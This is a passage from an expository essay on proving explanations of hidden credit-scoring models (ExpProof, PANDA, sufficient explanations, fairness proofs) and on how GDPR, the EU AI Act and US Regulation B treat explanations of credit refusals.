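4. The bank returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the agreed procedure with the committed model.
5. The applicant's software checks the proof without seeing the weights.

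The proof contains a bound on how much better any other linear model could fit the artificial applicants. Checking that this bound is close to zero takes much less work than repeating the search for the best fit. Yadav and colleagues tested the system on neural networks and random forests with three standard datasets. For neural networks and standard LIME, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes. The proof took up 13 kilobytes and checking it took 0.12 seconds, so an applicant could check it on a phone.

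ExpProof prevents a bank from making decisions with one model and explaining another, or from rerunning LIME until the result looks harmless. It proves that the bank ran LIME correctly, but not that LIME's output is true of the model. Most of the LIME explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues tested were insufficient, and a system like ExpProof could attach a valid proof to each of them.

A correct run of LIME can also produce an empty explanation. If an applicant is far from the decision boundary, all the artificial applicants near her may get the same decision, leaving LIME no difference to explain. Yadav and colleagues offer a variant that looks for the nearest point with a different decision and explains that point instead. The applicant should know which version she received, because the variant describes how the model treats people unlike her.

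### What PANDA proves about a hidden model

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that proves a network is robust around an input, meaning that its decision stays the same as long as no feature changes by more than a radius ε.

The provider first runs CROWN, a fast incomplete verifier, outside the proof. CROWN encloses the output of each unit between two straight lines. If a ReLU unit's input lies between −1 and 3, for example, its output never rises above the line that runs from 0 at one end to 3 at the other. CROWN combines these lines through all the layers to bound the network's final scores. The provider then commits to the weights and all the intermediate results, and proves that each result follows from the ones before it.

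An auditor can check a line by looking at only a few points. For a ReLU unit, it is enough that the upper line matches the unit's output at both ends of the interval. For the smoothly curved functions that some networks use, Zhong and colleagues show that it is enough to check the ends and the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line.

| Network | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof | CROWN alone |
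|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers, 20 hidden units per layer | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB | 0.0001 s |
| Digits, 4 layers, 1,024 hidden units per layer | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 0.44 s |
| The same size with curved units (sigmoid) | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB | 0.47 s |
| Medical questions, 2 layers, 128 hidden units per layer | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB | 0.0001 s |

The four-layer networks have 2.9 million parameters, and each proof ran on a single processor core. For the large ReLU network, keeping the model secret made proving about 500 times slower than running CROWN. FairProof, an earlier system, handled networks of only about 100 parameters and could not finish even the smallest digit network in the table.

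These times cover only claims that CROWN could establish. It succeeded for all 100 digits tested on the large ReLU network, but for only 54 of 100 inputs on the medical questions and 3 of 100 on a network that detects text written by robots. In the other cases, an auditor would receive no proof and could not tell whether the network was not robust or CROWN's limits were too loose to show that it was.

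PANDA also replaces decimal numbers with whole numbers, because zero-knowledge proofs work poorly with ordinary computer arithmetic. In the tests, this changed none of the results that CROWN had certified, but Zhong and colleagues have not proved that it never does. An accepted proof therefore does not strictly guarantee robustness, even for the rounded network. The auditor faces much the same gap between the verified and the deployed network that Szász and colleagues describe. Zhong and colleagues cite another new system, Azkaban, which controls the rounding errors but takes longer and produces larger proofs.

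The program Zhong and colleagues tested leaves out the zero-knowledge part for simplicity. They expect adding it would increase proving time by a small constant factor, and they warn against using the current version to protect a confidential model.

Song and colleagues' system hides the applicant's data from the provider and the model from the applicant. But according to Zhong and colleagues, it assumes that the provider follows the protocol, and outsiders cannot check the result afterwards, so an auditor who suspects the provider cannot rely on it.

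### From robustness to a sufficient explanation

A sufficient explanation within a radius is a robustness claim in which the explaining features may not change at all. We can write both claims with a width wᵢ for each feature:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ wᵢ for every feature i, then f(x′) = f(x).

Every width equals ε for robustness, whereas for a sufficient explanation S the width is 0 for the features in S and ε for the others. Bassan and colleagues make the same point when they express sufficiency as an ordinary query to a verifier.

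PANDA's method appears to allow this. Its calculations use the radius only where they turn linear limits into numbers. The upper limits of a layer are

U = A₊(x + ε1) + A₋(x − ε1) + d,

where A₊ and A₋ contain the positive and negative coefficients, d is a constant and 1 is a list of ones. Replacing ε1 with the list of widths w leaves the rest of the proof unchanged, and w can be as public as ε already is. The program would need one small repair. A unit that depends only on fixed features has an interval of zero length, and the usual formula for its upper line would then divide by zero. Any line through the single remaining point would pass the check.

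Zhong and colleagues used the same radius for all features and did not test this extension, so it is an inference from their equations. The numerical lending model illustrates how the extension would work for an applicant with A = B = P = 1.

| Claim | Width of A | Width of B | Width of P | Lowest possible score | Approval guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust to changes in everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
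| {B} is sufficient | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | No |
| {A, B} is sufficient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| {B, P} is sufficient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Yes |

Separate widths would also solve the problem that a small radius causes for yes/no features, because P could have a width of 1 while income has a width of 5,000 euros. The proof would still cover impossible values of P, however, and might fail because of them. Separate lower and upper limits would exclude the impossible values below 0 and above 1.

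The extra computing time looks manageable. For the large digit network, the provider can run the deletion procedure with CROWN outside the proof in about six minutes (0.44 seconds for each of 784 pixels). Only the final set needs a cryptographic proof, which takes about four more minutes. The provider cannot use CROWN to show that a listed feature is needed, and would have to find a counterexample by other means and prove that the committed model gives it a different decision.

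An applicant would learn from such a proof that her income and clean record guarantee the committed model's decision within the stated widths, subject to the rounding problem. ExpProof's proof would show her only that the bank had run a popular program as promised.

### Asking for a proof of fairness instead

If a provider can prove statements about a hidden model, an auditor looking for discrimination could skip explanations and ask for a proof that P makes no difference. This is Bordt and colleagues' objection, and it is stronger here because the auditor can follow their advice without access to the model.

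For a single decision, the two kinds of proof are closely related. A proof that the decision stays the same when only P changes also proves that the set of all other features is sufficient. That set may list thirty features, which makes it useless as an explanation, but its sufficiency means that changing P alone would not change the decision. If P is a yes/no feature, the provider can prove this without a verifier, using a zero-knowledge proof of what the committed model decides when P is switched.

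To check the whole model, the auditor would want a proof that no two permitted applicants who differ only in P get different decisions, which is harder to produce. PANDA's proofs cover only the surroundings of one input, and CROWN's limits would probably be too loose over the whole range of applicants. Other systems, such as FairZK and OATH, prove fairness for the whole model, but Zhong and colleagues point out that they use aggregate statistics. Equal approval rates do not rule out that P decides individual cases, since a lender could approve some members of the group because of P and refuse as many others for the same reason.

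An auditor can also infer more from a lender's refusal to provide a proof when the claim is about fairness. A lender whose model discriminates against an applicant cannot prove that P made no difference to her, but he can always prove that some explanation of her rejection is sufficient, even if it is just the complete list of her features. The auditor can safely count a missing proof against a lender only if an honest lender could have produced one. An honest lender could do so for a yes/no feature and a single decision, but often could not if the claim depends on an incomplete verifier, as the 3 successes in 100 attempts show.

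A proof of fairness covers only the property the auditor thought to ask about. If she asks about sex and the model relies on postcode, the lender can still give her a valid proof. A sufficient explanation that lists the postcode would at least draw her attention to it. An explanation can also show an applicant which details to check for mistakes. And it can reveal a dependence that switching the protected feature cannot, as in Cooper and Bousdira's example of parental leave.

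The objection therefore holds for audits of a known protected feature, where the auditor should ask for the proof of fairness first. Explanations remain useful for finding dependences that nobody specified in advance, and for people who want to know why they were refused.

### What a commitment leaves open

A commitment fixes a set of weights, but the lender could still use another model for customers. To prevent this, every decision letter would have to include a proof that the committed model reached that decision from the applicant's data. If the other model refused an applicant whom the committed model would approve, the lender could not produce a valid proof for the refusal letter.

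This works only if everyone checks against the same commitment. Otherwise the lender could commit to one model for members of the group and another for everyone else. A public register of commitments would prevent this and show when the lender replaced his model. The applicant must also be able to see the data the proof refers to. She can recognise a wrong income, but she may be unable to check a credit score the lender bought from another company. If an employee or a separate rule can overturn the model's decision, no proof about the model covers that step.

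Producing a proof for every decision would take considerable computing power. At PANDA's speed for its largest ReLU network, proofs for 1,000 decisions would take one processor core about 63 hours. If the lender may instead choose which decisions to provide proofs for, it can pick the harmless ones. Zhong and colleagues warn that providers could present certificates selectively.

The lender can also still choose among true explanations, such as {A, B} and {B, P} in the lending example, and prove whichever he prefers. But cryptography could make a published testing order enforceable without giving the auditor the model. She would need the following from the lender:

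- a proof that the final set is sufficient, which also shows that he was right to free every feature he freed
- for each feature he kept, a counterexample that agrees with the applicant on all the other features still fixed when he tested that feature, with a proof that the committed model decides it differently

Suppose the rule is to test A, then B, then P, and the lender reports {A, B} for the applicant who has all three features. A was tested while B and P were still fixed at 1, so to justify keeping it, the lender must produce a counterexample, which would be an applicant with B = P = 1 whom the model rejects. No counterexample exists, because the model approves everyone with those values, and only {B, P} passes the check.

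This follows from the definitions, and neither ExpProof nor PANDA includes it. It also requires a counterexample for every feature in the explanation. Current methods often fail to find these for large networks. When they succeed, the lender no longer decides whether P appears in the letter, as long as someone else has set the testing order and the permitted changes.

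## What the law asks of an explanation

A lender has little reason to pay for proofs unless a law or regulator requires them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's AI Act and the US rules on refusing credit already require explanations of credit decisions, but none of them requires exactly what a sufficient explanation provides.

### A letter that names only the default

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant whose file shows a recent default (B = 0) and gives {B} as the explanation. She learns that the default alone guarantees a refusal, whatever her income or group membership. If she never defaulted, she knows which entry to correct.

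She cannot tell from the letter whether she would get the loan without the default, because the lender can truthfully send the same letter to four kinds of applicant, and only some of them would get the loan without it.

| Her other details | Decision without the default | What she must change to get the loan |
|---|---|---|
| High income, in the protected group | Approve | The default |
| High income, outside the group | Approve | The default |
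| No high income, in the group | Approve, but only because of her group | The default |
| No high income, outside the group | Refuse | The default and her income |

An applicant in the last row could wait until the default no longer counts, reapply, and be refused again, even though the first letter was true.

Her refusal's other explanation, {A, P}, contains the information she needed. Any change that brings approval must alter at least one feature in every sufficient explanation, because an explanation left untouched would still guarantee the refusal. She therefore has to change B and either A or P. With yes/no features, the smallest change that alters at least one feature in every subset-minimal explanation always reverses the decision. She could thus work out how to get the loan from a complete list of explanations, but such lists can be very long, and this one would also reveal that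 the lender uses P. She could instead learn from a counterfactual explanation that she needs a clean record and a high income.

### The European Court of Justice on credit scores

The European Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract for 10 euros a month based on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy. But the information the agency gave CK suggested that her credit was very good.

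A court in Vienna had to decide what more the agency had to tell CK. The court's expert wanted her to receive her data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check this information, he also wanted her to have a list of the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list resembles the pooled cases in Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's audits, except that CK would also have had the formula. The court feared that companies could give people false information if they had no way to check it.

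On 27 February 2025, the European Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, even if its system is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement.

{B} is short enough to meet the demand for brevity, but its proof, full of multipliers and cases, would be no easier for applicants to read than a formula. A lender would therefore have to put the explanation in the letter and give the proof to someone able to check it.

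The Court also said that the Vienna court could accept an explanation that tells CK how far different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation does this directly. {B} does only part of it, because it identifies changes that would have made no difference. The Court did not require this form, so a sufficient explanation could still be acceptable, especially if the lender added a counterfactual.

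A more serious gap is that a sufficient explanation may not show people which of their personal data the company used, which they must be able to understand. The lender's model takes three facts about each applicant, and {B} includes only one. If "used" covers everything the model takes into account, the lender must also disclose income and group membership. The applicant would then learn that P is an input, even though a sufficient explanation of her refusal need not mention it. If "used" covers only data that affected her own result, {B} might be enough. The judgment does not settle which reading is correct, although the first seems closer to its focus on how the system works.

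The words "actually applied" support the case for provable explanations. A company that gives a false account of its model has not explained the procedure it applied, even if the account is easy to read. A valid proof about a stand-in model also fails to explain that procedure.

It is less clear how anyone would check that an explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check this herself. The European Court answered that question together with two others, and its ruling does not give her that right. Another part of the same article lets her check her personal data, but the explanation could still be wrong even if the data are correct.

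If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the authority or court must weigh the competing interests in each case.

This procedure could give an auditor the access that neural-network verifiers need, which would make cryptographic proofs unnecessary. Under the GDPR, supervisory authorities can demand all the information they need for their tasks, and their staff are bound to secrecy. But the ruling requires the authority or court only to balance the interests. The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court should independently check that the information is accurate, and the ruling doesn't answer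 that question.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. As the trade association Leaseurope notes, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

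The GDPR right in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 has no such limit, so it can also cover a loan officer's decision based on a score. {B} plausibly gives the refused applicant the main element of the decision. But she can't learn from the explanation or its proof what role the system played, such as whether the officer could overrule it or looked at anything else.

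It is uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply. The law that amended the Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to a law firm's summary, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026 and the amendments postponed only some obligations. The main postponement, according to another firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, is that Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, from 2 December 2027.

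Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. A lender could therefore argue that its system will not legally be high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can invoke Article 86 against the lender before then. The wording seems to favour the earlier date, but applicants cannot count on it until a court or an authority settles the question.

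### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify a consumer of a refusal. The lender must give specific reasons or tell the consumer of the right to request them within 60 days. The reasons given must include the principal reasons for the refusal, and saying that the consumer failed to reach the required score is not enough.

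The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, "length of residence" is acceptable even though it does not say whether the applicant had lived somewhere too briefly. American law thus does not require the lender to tell an applicant how to get approved, and a letter that gives the applicant's recent default as the reason would probably comply.

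One of the commentary's rules matches sufficient explanations unusually well. If a single negative factor triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor. A factor triggers an automatic refusal exactly when it is a sufficient explanation of the refusal on its own, as {B} is. A verifier could therefore find such factors even in a network whose developers never wrote such a rule. The commentary's wording refers to methods that "call for" automatic denial, so it is unclear whether the duty extends to patterns a network learned from data.

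The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons from a credit score. A creditor can pick the factors on which the applicant's points are furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed.

The numerical lending model gives 2 points for B and 1 each for A and P, and requires 2.5 to pass. The applicants who only just pass have 3 points. If all eight profiles are equally common, these applicants average 2 points for B and 0.5 each for A and P. The table shows how far two refused applicants fall below these averages. Neither has a high income or belongs to the group.

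| Applicant | Shortfall on B | Shortfall on A | Shortfall on P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent default | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean record | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the applicant with the default, B is clearly the main reason. Comparing her with the average of all applicants gives the same order, with shortfalls of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. But the deletion procedure returns {A, P} for her if it tests B first. That explanation is provably sufficient and subset-minimal, yet it omits B, which ranks first under both official methods. A lender who sent it would probably break the rule against omitting a principal reason, even with the proof, because the rule concerns which reasons mattered most and sufficiency does not rank them.

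For the applicant with a clean record, both official methods give equal weight to income and group membership, and her only sufficient explanation is {A, P}. A lender who wrote only "income" would name a real factor but hide an equally important one. A verifier would detect the omission. The lender has the most reason to mislead in this case, because an honest letter would amount to admitting discrimination.

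Longer explanations fit the law less well. The commentary sets no maximum number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Sufficient explanations for the German credit data average nine features, so a lender would often have to choose between giving a helpful number of reasons and giving a sufficient set.

The name of a feature can also differ from the legal reason. In ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026), a bank asks how to explain why it refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with steady income and good credit. The bank could not determine whether the income would continue. The trade magazine advises against citing "insufficient income" or "immigration status" unless one of them was the actual reason, and suggests wording about the continuity of income. Suppose a model had made this decision and would have approved the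 applicant if only the immigration status had been different. Every sufficient explanation would then include that status. The magazine's advice, though not an official ruling, shows that a lender's lawyers may describe a decision differently from a program that lists the model's inputs.

### What changed in the United States in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that on 12 May 2025 it withdrew two circulars specifically about explanations of complex models. One had told lenders who use AI that they could not rely on the CFPB's sample list of reasons if those reasons did not specifically and accurately describe the refusal. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the consumer law organisation NCLC, notes that the withdrawal notice did not question the content of any of the withdrawn documents. The duty to give accurate reasons never depended on the circulars and remains in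 Regulation B and its commentary.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, mainly changing its rules on discrimination rather than those on refusal letters. Lenders could previously be liable under the regulation for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the regulation no longer provides for this liability. It still forbids treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, but it forbids neutral criteria only if they are proxies designed or applied with the intention of favouring or harming a group.

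This brings the federal rule closer to a test that a verifier can run, whether P itself changes decisions. Proxies are harder to assess because a sufficient explanation can show that a refusal rests on the applicant's postcode, but not why the lender included postcodes in the model.

Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports that a lawsuit against the revised rule is continuing, so the change may not last. It also reports that Illinois has enacted its own disparate-impact standard for credit decisions. An auditor working under that standard would still need statistics on how each group fares, which explanations of single decisions do not provide.

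### Whether any rule asks for proof

None of these three sets of rules requires a lender to prove that an explanation is correct. The European Court of Justice requires a description of the procedure actually applied, and the CFPB requires accurate reasons, but neither prescribes how a lender must establish that it has met the requirement. The CFPB's commentary expressly allows various methods of selecting reasons. A proof could still help a lender who has to defend an explanation, if the lender can also show that the proof applies to the model it used.

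Technical standards could require more than the laws do. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists late standards as one reason why complying with the AI Act has been harder than expected. The amended Act requires the European Commission to request standards for Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which cover the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of the companies involved. Article 86 is outside those sections, so the standards may not include a test for explanations of individual decisions.

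The legal texts also contain no case in which a regulator or court used a formal explanation, but this is weak evidence about practice, since such a case would more likely appear in an inspection file than in a regulation. The closest parallel is the Vienna expert's list. With the formula, CK's values and the intervals, a competent reader could work out which of her data were enough to produce the result, and wouldn't need a verifier if the formula only added up points.
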